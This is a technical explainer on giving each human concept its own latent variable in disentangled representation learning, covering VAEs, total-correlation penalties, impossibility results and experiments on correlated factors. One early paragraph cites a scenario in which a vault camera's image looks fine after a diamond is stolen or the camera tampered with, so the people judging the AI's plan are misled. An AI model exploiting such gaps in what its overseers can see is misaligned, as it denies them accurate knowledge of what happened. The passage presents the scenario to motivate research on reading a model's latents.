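# One latent variable per human concept: what happens when concepts are correlated, nested or vague

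## Giving each human concept its own latent variable

A neural network turns its input into long lists of internal numbers before it produces an output, and ordinary training doesn't tie any one of those numbers to a property that a person could name. Disentangled representation learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to train networks so that each of a small set of internal numbers follows one property of the input, such as the size of an object in a picture, and stays the same when other properties change.

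A *latent variable*, or latent, is a number, not present in the data, that a model computes from an input to summarise some aspect of it. A *factor of variation* is a property of the world that differs between data points and helped to produce them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual picture, in which the factors first take their values, such as which object is present and where it stands, and an observation such as an image is then generated from those values. A *concept* is a property or category that people have a word for and can apply to examples. Giving each concept its own latent therefore requires two matches, one between latents and factors and one between factors and words. Most of the theory deals with the first match and assumes the second.

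Suppose each photo in a collection has four yes-or-no labels, for whether the thing in it is an animal, a dog, furry, or large. Half of the photos show an animal and a fifth show a dog. Ideally, a network would have one latent for each label, and the "dog" latent would be high for dogs, low for everything else, and the same whether or not the thing is furry or large. This has a problem even in theory, because it is hard to picture a dog that isn't an animal.

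Named latents could help AI safety researchers find out what a model has inferred. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, the picture can still look fine. But the predictor had to work out the tampering to forecast the picture, so that information must be somewhere in its internal variables. A variable that people could read as "the diamond is still in the room" would show what the predictor had inferred, whatever the camera shows. The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is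 there. ARC's announcement of the report describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Training a second network to answer questions about easy cases does not solve this, because a network that translates the predictor's variables and one that works out what a human viewer would conclude give the same answers on all of those cases. Some newer safety proposals name the variables from the start. The "Scientist AI" design of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, uses a vast set of true-or-false variables, each named with a natural-language statement, but the paper warns that surface wording alone does not fix a variable's meaning.

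### The variational autoencoder

Most attempts to learn such latents without labels start from the variational autoencoder (VAE). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced this model, which trains two neural networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a photo $x$ and outputs two numbers for each latent, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, which describe a bell curve of plausible values. The model then draws a value from that curve by computing $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a standard bell curve. This formula lets the training signal pass back through the draw to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The decoder takes the drawn values and outputs a probability distribution over photos, and it does well if it gives the original photo a high probability.

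For one photo, the loss that training makes as small as possible is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over latents, $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over photos, and $p(z)$ is the *prior*, a distribution over latents that the designer fixes in advance. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder cannot rebuild the photo from the latents. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical.

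For a single latent with a standard bell curve as its prior, the second term is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. It is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and a latent with those values for every photo carries no information. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$ it is about 0.8. A latent that carries information is therefore worth using only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it adds to this term. Without the term, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the encoder could collapse to a fixed map and the VAE would become an ordinary autoencoder; the prior also keeps the space of latents well covered, which matters because a decoder produces meaningless output from regions that no photo maps to.

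Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the formula by splitting the log-probability that the model gives to a photo into two parts. One is $-\mathcal{L}(x)$, and the other is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the one that would exactly invert the decoder. The divergence is never negative, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data and makes the encoder a better inverse of the decoder.

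The VAE objective contains nothing about concepts. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) points out that it imposes no structure on the latents beyond similarity to the prior. The usual prior gives every latent its own standard bell curve, independent of the others. Several successors of the VAE push harder for this independence, either by giving more weight to the term that keeps the latents close to the prior or by adding a penalty for dependence between latents.

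### Disentanglement and the independence assumption

Locatello and colleagues describe the intuition behind a disentangled representation as a change in one factor leading to a change in one latent, and they add that no single formal definition is widely accepted. A common formal definition, which Träuble and colleagues use, is based on the map from the factors $c_1,\dots,c_n$ to the latents $z_1,\dots,z_n$ that they produce. The *Jacobian* of this map is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial z_i/\partial c_j$, the rate at which latent $i$ changes when factor $j$ changes slightly and the other factors stay fixed. The representation is disentangled if this table is diagonal up to reordering, meaning that each row and each column has exactly one non-zero entry.

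With two factors, size and brightness, two possible tables are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the table on the left, the first latent follows brightness and the second follows size, so the representation is disentangled even though the order is swapped and the scales differ. In the table on the right, both latents change with both factors, so the representation is not disentangled. The definition allows a latent to record size in centimetres, its logarithm, or its negative. The guarantees in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) likewise leave only the order of the factors and the scale of each one undetermined.

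Yes-or-no concepts have no derivatives, so applying the definition to the four photo concepts requires a substitute for derivatives. The natural one is to flip one concept, hold the other three fixed, and check whether only one latent changes. This assumes that each concept can change while the others stay fixed.

Alongside the definition comes an assumption about the data. Most of the methods take it that the factors are independent, so that their joint probability is the product of the separate ones:

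$$p(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(c_i).$$

The assumption that the true factors are independent is a claim about the world that produced the photos, whereas the independence of the latents in the VAE's prior is the designer's choice. The assumption is attractive because, if the true factors are independent, latents that come out independent look like good candidates for them. Popular test collections such as dSprites and Shapes3D satisfy it by design, since they show simple shapes in every combination of position, size and so on. Träuble and colleagues consider pictures of people, where foot length and body height would have to be independent, so a collection would need as many short people with large feet as short people with small feet. Real collections aren't like that, although anyone can imagine a person's feet growing while their height stays the same.

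### Why unlabelled data cannot single out the latents

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that even if this assumption holds, an unlimited supply of photos is not enough to give each concept its own latent variable. For any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density (roughly, continuous factors), infinitely many one-to-one maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input.

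Two factors are enough to see why. Let size $c_1$ and brightness $c_2$ be independent, each with a standard bell curve. Plotted against each other, the photos form a round cloud of points. Now turn the cloud by 45 degrees, which gives new variables

$$u = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

A round cloud looks the same after a rotation, so $u$ and $v$ still follow independent standard normal distributions, although each is a blend of size and brightness. Suppose one decoder draws photos from $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a second receives $u$ and $v$, undoes the rotation, and then proceeds like the first. The two models produce the same photos equally often, so we cannot tell from any number of photos which model has disentangled latents and which has thoroughly entangled ones.

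The proof extends this to other shapes of cloud. It passes each factor through its own cumulative distribution function so that the values spread evenly between 0 and 1, converts those values to a bell curve, applies a rotation that mixes all the coordinates, and then reverses the first two steps. The authors remark that this may not surprise people who know nonlinear independent component analysis, the older study of recovering independent sources from a scrambled signal, because Hyvärinen and Pajunen found much the same obstacle in 1999.

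The theorem rules out success for arbitrary data and an arbitrary method, but a method may still succeed if its *inductive biases*, the assumptions built into it, suit the data. Researchers are still looking for suitable biases. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) prove in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that, under certain conditions, neither labels nor independence between the factors is needed. The main conditions are that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions and that every combination of their values can occur.

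Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods happened to have the right biases. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with fifty random starting points for each strength. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. They also tested whether good runs could be picked out without labels, by taking the settings that scored best on one data set and using them on another. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% of the time when the scoring method also changed, which is little better than chance. Some of the 12,000 models were well disentangled, but identifying them required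 labels.

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues therefore tried adding a few labels in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019). They trained over 52,000 more models on four of the data sets, using the true factor values for 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred labelled images, between 0.01% and 0.5% of a data set, were enough to identify good runs, and using the same labels in training worked better still. Labels rounded to five values, or with one in ten replaced at random, worked nearly as well, and labels for only two of the factors still helped. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes a learner that never observes the factors. But the factors in all four data sets are independent by construction, so the experiments could not show how well a few labels work when concepts are correlated.

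### Four concepts that are not independent

The photo concepts are correlated in more than one way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the photos show something furry and 90% of the dogs are furry. If the two concepts were independent, only 40% of the dogs would be furry.

| Combination | Share if independent | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| dog and furry | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| dog and not furry | 0.12 | 0.02 |
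| dog and animal | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| dog and not an animal | 0.10 | 0 |

The standard measure of such a gap is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Mutual information is measured in bits and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Before anything else is known about a photo, the uncertainty about whether it shows a dog is 0.722 bits. Knowing whether it shows an animal reduces this to 0.485 bits on average, so the mutual information between "dog" and "animal" is about 0.24 bits. For "dog" and "furry" it is about 0.20 bits.

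The two figures are close, but the pairs of concepts are related in different ways. "Dog" and "furry" are *correlated*. Hairless dogs make up only 2% of the photos, but each one is evidence that the two concepts are separate, and a larger or better-chosen collection would contain more of them. "Dog" and "animal" are *nested*. Every dog is an animal, so even the largest collection won't contain a dog that isn't an animal. The test of flipping one concept while holding the others fixed makes sense for "furry", because one can shave a dog. But in a photo of a dog, "animal" can't change from yes to no while "dog" stays fixed, and in a photo of a teapot, "dog" can't change from no to yes unless "animal" changes too. Mutual information doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, not whether a combination is rare or impossible.

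"Large" has had no probability so far because it raises a third kind of problem, which is that the concept is *vague*. A wolfhound is a large dog and a chihuahua is not, but many breeds in between are borderline cases, where no fact about the animal settles the question. Vagueness undermines the product formula's assumption that each photo has a definite value of "large" whose probability can be multiplied by the others, though it is not strictly a form of dependence. Annotators who must answer yes or no will each have to draw a line, and the share of large things in the collection then depends on where they draw it.

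Where annotators draw the line for "large" can also create a correlation. Annotators who judge a dog's size against other dogs will call a wolfhound large, but those who judge it against everything in the collection, including elephants and lorries, may not. In the second case hardly any dog counts as large, so "large" and "dog" become strongly dependent even though the photos are the same.

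## What independence penalties do to correlated factors

The successors of the VAE that push harder for independent latents all do so through the distribution of latents across the whole collection. To draw from this distribution, pick a photo at random and then draw latent values from the encoder's distribution for that photo. With $N$ photos the formula is

$$q(z)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(z|x_n),$$

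and the latents are independent when $q(z)$ equals the product of the separate distributions $q(z_1)$, $q(z_2)$ and so on. Pushing $q(z)$ towards such a product helps if the true factors are independent. If they aren't, the correct latents depend on each other too, and the same push counts against them.

### How the penalties work

In 2017 Higgins and colleagues, in *Beta-VAE*, introduced a method that multiplies the divergence term of the VAE loss by a number β greater than 1. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the effect as a tighter limit on how much the latents can carry, which also makes them more independent. A variant called AnnealedVAE changes that limit progressively during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the divergence term, averaged over all photos, into three parts:

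$$\underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{information}} \;+\; \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{fit to the prior}}.$$

The information part is the mutual information between a photo and its latents. *Total correlation* measures how far the latents are from independence, and it is zero only when all of them are independent. The last part measures how far each latent's own distribution is from its bell curve in the prior. A larger β penalizes all three parts more heavily, so the encoder discards information about the photos as it reduces the dependence between latents, and reconstructions get worse.

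Chen and colleagues therefore put the extra weight on total correlation alone, in a method called β-TCVAE. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, independently proposed an equivalent method, FactorVAE. Its loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(x_n) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{TC}(z), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\ln\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary VAE loss and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. An exact calculation would need a pass through the whole collection at every step. FactorVAE avoids this by training a small classifier to tell real sets of latent values from shuffled ones, in which each value comes from a different photo. Shuffling destroys any dependence, so the better the classifier can tell the two apart, the higher the total correlation. β-TCVAE uses a weighted estimate from each training batch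 and needs no classifier.

DIP-VAE, from Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, penalises covariance instead. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the encoder's means across the collection, the method adds

$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 \;+\; \lambda_d\sum_i (C_{ii}-1)^2$$

to the loss. The first sum pushes each pair of latents towards zero correlation, and the second keeps each latent's variance near 1. DIP-VAE-II, a second version, applies the same formula to the covariance of the sampled latents, noise included. Covariance captures only linear dependence, but a single batch is enough to estimate it.

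Kim and Mnih warn that a low total correlation is weak evidence of disentanglement by itself, since latents that don't depend on the photo have a total correlation of zero. They also acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement doesn't allow factors to be correlated or hierarchical, and that it suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) still uses the penalty to define "fully disentangled" VAEs.

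### What the correct latents cost

Let $c_1$ be a person's height and $c_2$ their foot length, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose both follow bell curves with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure). For two such variables with correlation $\rho$, total correlation has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{TC} = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2) = -\tfrac12\ln(1-0.64) \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

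A model with one latent for height and one for foot length therefore has a total correlation of 0.51 nats. Rotating these latents by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example that blended size and brightness, gives the sum and difference axes $u=(c_1+c_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(c_1-c_2)/\sqrt2$. Their variances are $1+0.8=1.8$ and $1-0.8=0.2$, and their correlation is zero. Because $u$ and $v$ are jointly Gaussian, zero correlation means they are independent, so the total correlation falls to zero, but each latent now mixes height with foot length.

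| Latents (encoder noise left out) | Total correlation | Fit to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| height; foot length | 0.51 | 0 |
| sum; difference | 0 | 0.51 |
| sum; difference, each rescaled to variance 1 | 0 | 0 |
| height; foot length relative to height | 0 | 0 |

Rotating the axes only moves the penalty from one column to the other, because variances of 1.8 and 0.2 don't match the prior's variance of 1. Rescaling then removes the penalty completely. The rescaled cloud of points is round, so any further rotation also has no penalty. The last row shows one of these rotations, which consists of height, $c_1$, and $(c_2-0.8\,c_1)/0.6$, which is how long the feet are compared with what is usual at that height. This is the closest any of these rotations comes to the right answer. None of them gives height and foot length themselves, because those are correlated and every rotated pair is uncorrelated.

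A decoder can undo any of these transformations, so the blended latents allow equally good reconstructions, and the reconstruction term does not offset the penalty on the correct latents. With $\gamma=10$, FactorVAE would add 5.1 nats to the loss for the correct latents and nothing for the blends.

### Why a model that matches correlated data must be entangled

The correct latents are at a disadvantage even without an added penalty, as Träuble and colleagues proved in 2021 (Proposition 1). Their proof assumes that the model has a fixed prior under which the latents are independent, that the true factors are not independent, and that some smooth map with a smooth inverse turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. Under these conditions, a model can reach the best possible likelihood, generating images with exactly the frequencies of the true data, if and only if its latents are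 entangled with respect to the true factors.

If each latent follows one factor, drawing the latents independently also draws the factors independently. A disentangled model of the height example would therefore produce tall people with short feet as often as tall people with long feet. In the example population, someone one standard deviation above average on both measures is about 85 times as common as someone one standard deviation above on height and one below on foot length. The disentangled model thus assigns too much probability to rare combinations and too little to common ones.

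The proof makes the same point with the change-of-variables formula for densities. If $f$ maps factors to latents, the model's distribution over factors is

$$p_\theta(c) = p\big(f(c)\big)\,\big|\det J_f(c)\big|,$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian. When the Jacobian is diagonal up to reordering, each latent depends on one factor, the determinant is a product of one-factor terms, and the whole right-hand side splits into a product. So $p_\theta(c)$ makes the factors independent and cannot equal the true distribution. If every image determines its factors, the best disentangled model falls short of the best likelihood by exactly the total correlation of the factors, which is 0.51 nats per image in the example.

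By the impossibility theorem, the correct latents can score at least as well as the entangled ones when the factors are independent, but they score worse when the factors are correlated. However, Proposition 1 covers only smooth maps, so it does not apply to yes-or-no concepts. It also describes the optimum, whereas real training only raises a lower bound on the likelihood, using networks of limited size. The design of those networks could still favour the correct latents, and only experiments can show whether it does.

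### What thousands of trained models learned

In a small 2018 experiment, Chen and colleagues varied two pose factors in synthetic pictures of faces and sampled some combinations up to four times as often as others. They reported that β-TCVAE had "no problem" finding the correct factors in this toy setting, although good runs became rarer when the sampling was uneven.

Träuble and colleagues tested much stronger correlations in 2021, with 4,260 models in all. They built five training collections from three standard sets of images, correlating one pair of factors in each and sampling all other factors evenly. Put both correlated factors on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $d$ be the difference between their values. The probability of a combination was then proportional to

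$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},$$

so most images lay in a band around the diagonal, where the two values are equal, and $\sigma$ set the width of that band. A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. At $\sigma=0.7$ the formula makes a combination on the diagonal about 3 times as likely as one in the far corner. At $\sigma=0.4$ the ratio is about 23, and at $\sigma=0.2$ it is about 270,000. The four-to-one sampling of Chen and colleagues was therefore near the weak end of this range.

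The main part of the study covered 2,880 models trained without labels. They came from six methods (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE), each run with six penalty strengths and five random starting points. Three of the datasets had four levels of correlation, including no correlation, and the other two had only the strongest levels.

To measure whether two factors shared latents, Träuble and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the factors from the latents and recorded how important each latent was for each factor. They linked latents to factors wherever the importance exceeded a threshold, and lowered the threshold until the two factors became connected through shared latents. The threshold at that point is the pair's entanglement score, so a high score means some latent matters a lot for both. The table gives averages over the 180 models for each setting.

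| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | None | Typical other pair, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Shapes3D: object colour, object size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
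| Shapes3D: object colour, viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |

On Shapes3D the effect is large but almost disappears at $\sigma=0.7$, which is consistent with what Chen and colleagues saw. It is much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, partly because the models separated the factors of those datasets poorly even without correlation, so there was less separation to lose. The results also depend on the measure. A version of the score based on mutual information rises from 0.14 to 0.34 on dSprites, but only from 0.49 to 0.54 on MPI3D.

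The results for the separate methods fit the worked example. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise total correlation directly, had the lowest scores on Shapes3D without correlation (0.03 and 0.05) and the highest at the strongest correlation (0.48 and 0.41). AnnealedVAE went from 0.11 to 0.32. The best-scoring model at the strongest correlation also had the two latents that the example predicts, one running along the diagonal, so that size and viewing angle changed together, and the other running across it. Träuble and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Rolinek and colleagues that VAEs tend to align their latents with such principal axes, which may explain why these two directions appear rather than some other rotation.

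Most overall disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem. They average over all factors, so one badly entangled pair hardly changes them, and they showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation. Even on the two correlated factors alone, the only score that tracked the entanglement was DCI, which measures how exclusively each latent helps predict one factor.

The entanglement also affects fairness. Suppose one of two correlated factors is a protected attribute, such as sex, and someone predicts the other factor from the latents. Träuble and colleagues measured unfairness as how much such predictions shifted with the protected factor, and found that it rose with the strength of the correlation. Earlier work had found some unfairness in unsupervised representations even without correlation.

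Later work has confirmed the main finding and extended it to several correlations at once. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 models with one, two or three correlated pairs, or with one factor correlated with all the others. They scored the models on uncorrelated test images, using the disentanglement part of DCI (0 to 100). For β-VAE on Shapes3D, the median was 70.7 without correlation, 71.6 with one pair at $\sigma=0.1$, 55.6 with two pairs and 37.1 with three. So the overall score again did not reflect the effect of a single pair, but it did reflect the effect of several. On dSprites, one pair was enough to cut the score from 32.2 to 9.5, which suggests that the small effect in the earlier study does not hold for every dataset. They also found that raising β under correlation made disentanglement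 worse.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a method that has no independence penalty and instead rewards latents whose recombinations give valid images. On Shapes3D its DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs at $\sigma=0.1$. The scores come from three random starting points and varied between runs by more than that drop. The method also differs from a VAE in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but the results suggest that the independence assumption causes much of the loss of disentanglement on correlated data, and that such data can still contain enough evidence to separate the factors.

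### Is a latent for body size good enough?

Blending correlated concepts into one latent is reasonable when the goal is to compress pictures of the same population or to generate more of them. If tall people nearly always have long feet, a latent for body size is a sensible summary of both measurements. In the worked example, the sum axis carries 90% of the total variance. Proposition 1 even implies that the best model will contain such blends.

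It fails when the question concerns one factor or the population changes. Someone whose height is one standard deviation above average and whose feet are one below is at exactly zero on the sum axis, so judging by the "size" latent, they are average in both. In the example population, height and foot length differ by this much in only about one person in 600, but a latent for height should be accurate for that person too. Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for wanting separate latents. A model that separates the factors should work better on people whose age or sex differs from those in its training data. Users may want to change one factor without changing the other. Fairness also requires keeping a protected attribute separate from whatever correlates with it.

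The sum and difference latents together lose no information, because height is $(u+v)/\sqrt2$. This is why a few labels can do much to repair such models. But a user would first have to discover the formula, and could not read or control height through any single latent. For some blends, the formula also depends on the training population. "Foot length relative to height" means relative to what was usual in that population, so the same latent would have to mean something else in another one.

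Still, "body size" is a concept people have a name for, and anyone who wanted that concept would count a latent for it as a success. Size and proportion describe a body as completely as height and foot length do, so choosing between the two pairs requires information from outside the data.

### Two repairs

Träuble and colleagues tried two ways of supplying that choice. One uses a few labelled images to correct a model after training. They used the labels to find the two latents that mattered most for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from those latents to the two factors, and replaced the latents with the regression's predictions. On Shapes3D, with size and viewing angle correlated at $\sigma=0.2$, 100 labelled images lowered the entanglement score for that pair from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 1,000 or 10,000 lowered it only a little further, to 0.15. At $\sigma=0.4$, 100 labels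 lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 for other pairs. So few labels can be enough because a linear regression on two latents has few parameters to estimate.

The linear repair fails if the two factors are spread over more than two latents, or if one of them, such as colour, has no natural order. Replacing the regression with a small neural network trained on 1,000 labels reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. The labels came from an even sample of all combinations, so in practice someone has to find and label the rare ones.

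The other repair uses Ada-GVAE, an algorithm from *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. It needs no labels, but it trains on pairs of images that differ in only some factors. For each latent, the algorithm computes the divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images. Where the divergence is small, it treats the latent as shared and replaces both distributions with their average. The decoder then reconstructs both images, and the model trains with the β-VAE loss. The simplest version is given the number of factors that changed. The practical version instead counts a divergence as small if it falls below a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest.

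Suppose the two images show people who differ only in foot length, and the algorithm allows just one latent to differ. With separate latents for height and foot length, one latent is enough to capture the difference. With sum and difference latents, both values change, the algorithm averages one of them away, and the reconstructions get worse. The correct latents still receive a total correlation penalty, but the blended latents now have higher reconstruction error.

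The algorithm's published guarantee assumes independent factors, so it does not cover correlated data. Träuble and colleagues tested the algorithm on such data in 360 models, using pairs of images that differed in one randomly chosen factor. When that factor was one of the correlated two, they chose its new value from those that usually occur with the other's value, so the pairs never broke the correlation and the change was often tiny. The models were much better disentangled than the unsupervised ones, often with perfect DCI scores at every strength of correlation. Unfairness fell too, occasionally to zero. Another 1,020 models gave similar results. In 720 of these, the changed factor could take any value, as if a hidden common cause had produced the correlation and an experimenter had then set the factor directly. In the other 300, one factor caused the other, and only the cause could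 vary freely.

These are the best results in the study, but they depend on pairs that differ in only one factor. Neighbouring frames in a video of a robot arm come close to this. Träuble and colleagues concede that such pairs may be impossible to obtain for people's sex or ethnicity, where fairness matters most.

### Combinations that never appeared in training

Träuble and colleagues took the best model trained on the most strongly correlated data and gave it images whose combinations of size and viewing angle had practically no chance of appearing in that data. Surprisingly, it reconstructed them well, even though two of its latents were entangled. In the plane of those two latents, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a slanted grid, and the new images fell where the grid would extend. Four other Shapes3D models had similar grids.

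*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) found nearly the reverse, that highly disentangled models failed on new combinations. The networks were trained to take two images and an instruction, such as "shape", and to output the first image with that property copied from the second. This produced well-separated latents. The training images left out whole ranges of combinations. In dSprites, for example, squares appeared only in the left half of the picture, while other shapes appeared in the right half too. When tested on a square on the right, the models typically drew another shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct place.

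Montero and colleagues traced the error to the encoder as well as the decoder, because the latents for the new images had shifted towards those of familiar ones. Encoders trained to output the true factor values made the same mistake. A special decoder that had handled unseen positions for a single shape failed when there were two shapes.

But the models succeeded when the missing combination involved factors that affect different parts of the image, such as floor colour and wall colour. Montero and colleagues call such factors non-interactive. Shape and position interact because they jointly determine the values of the same pixels, so a network has to learn how they combine.

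Differences in the factors tested explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. None of the five pairs that Träuble and colleagues correlated included shape, but every failure in the main experiments of Montero and colleagues did. Object colour and viewing angle affect largely different aspects of a picture, and size and viewing angle probably interact less than shape and position. The studies also removed combinations differently, since a correlation thins them out gradually and Montero and colleagues removed a whole block at once. The studies suggest that success with unseen combinations depends more on which factors are involved than on whether each has its own latent.

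Work since then mostly supports this. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) finds that even when a network receives perfectly disentangled latents, its later layers usually mix the factors again and superimpose memorised training examples. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that certain pairs of factors, such as size and height in MPI3D, were hard for most of the models it tested, and suggests interaction between factors as a possible cause. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that handling unseen combinations perfectly requires a representation that is a sum of components, one per concept, at right angles to each other. These components need not line up with single latents, so a slanted grid can still be such a sum.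 Its components may not be at right angles, though, because in the rescaled sum and difference axes of the worked example, the directions for height and foot length are 143 degrees apart. As of August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still described interacting factors as the case that existing approaches struggle with.

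## Training on labels for correlated concepts

With labels, nobody has to guess which latent follows which concept, but a latent can still use a correlated concept as evidence. Suppose people have marked every photo as "dog" or "not dog" and as "furry" or "not furry", and a network is trained to predict each label with one latent. Training will make the "dog" latent use fur whenever that improves its predictions on the training photos. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) works out the consequences in an example with two variables and proposes a different penalty.

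### Height and foot length with exact labels

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the height and foot length from the previous section. As before, each has variance 1, and their correlation in the training population is 0.8. In the test population they are uncorrelated. The network receives noisy measurements $x_1=s_1+n_1$ and $x_2=s_2+n_2$, and the labels are the true values. The paper's text gives the noise variance as 0.01, but only 0.1 reproduces its results.

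With plain supervision, the best linear prediction multiplies the covariance of the true values by the inverse covariance of the measurements:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.8\\0.8&1.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.57}\begin{pmatrix}0.46&0.08\\0.08&0.46\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.14\\0.14&0.81\end{pmatrix}.$$

The estimate of height is 0.81 times the measured height plus 0.14 times the measured foot length. The second term helps because foot length is indirect evidence about height and offsets some of the noise. In the training population the estimates explain 91.9% of the variance. In the test population foot length is no longer evidence about height, and the mean squared error rises to

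$$(1-0.81)^2+0.14^2+0.1\,(0.81^2+0.14^2)\approx 0.124,$$

which leaves 87.6% explained. The labels were exact and the data unlimited, yet each latent mixes both factors, because mixing is the best way to predict height in the training population.

Now add a penalty that forces the two latents to be independent. As in the previous section, training can rescale the sum and difference axes, which have variances of 1.9 and 0.3 for these measurements, and then rotate them without any penalty, so it can choose the rotation that predicts the labels best. That rotation turns the axes back by 45 degrees and gives

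$$z_1 = 1.28\,x_1-0.55\,x_2,\qquad z_2=-0.55\,x_1+1.28\,x_2.$$

The correlation between $z_1$ and height is 0.836, so $z_1$ explains $0.836^2$, or 69.8%, of the variance in height. Scaled to predict height best, $z_1$ gives the estimate $1.07x_1-0.46x_2$. Because it subtracts foot length, this estimate is too low for tall people with long feet, and tall people usually have long feet. At test time the estimate explains 65.0% of the variance in height. Noise is only part of the problem, since even with perfect measurements two independent linear latents could explain no more than 80%.

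Funke and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 generalizes this example. If $I(s_1;s_2)>0$, then forcing $I(z_1;z_2)=0$ leaves $I(z_k;s_k)<H(s_k)$ for at least one $k$, where $H(s_k)$ is the total uncertainty about label $k$. This is because latents that each determined their own label would share at least as much information as the labels do. In the photo collection, "dog" and "furry" share 0.20 bits, so two latents that determine those labels must also share at least 0.20 bits. If a penalty pushes the information they share to zero, at least one latent can no longer fully determine its label.

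### Penalising only the excess dependence

The alternative is to allow the dependence that the labels themselves have and to penalise the rest. *Conditional mutual information* measures how much two variables still reveal about each other once a third is known:

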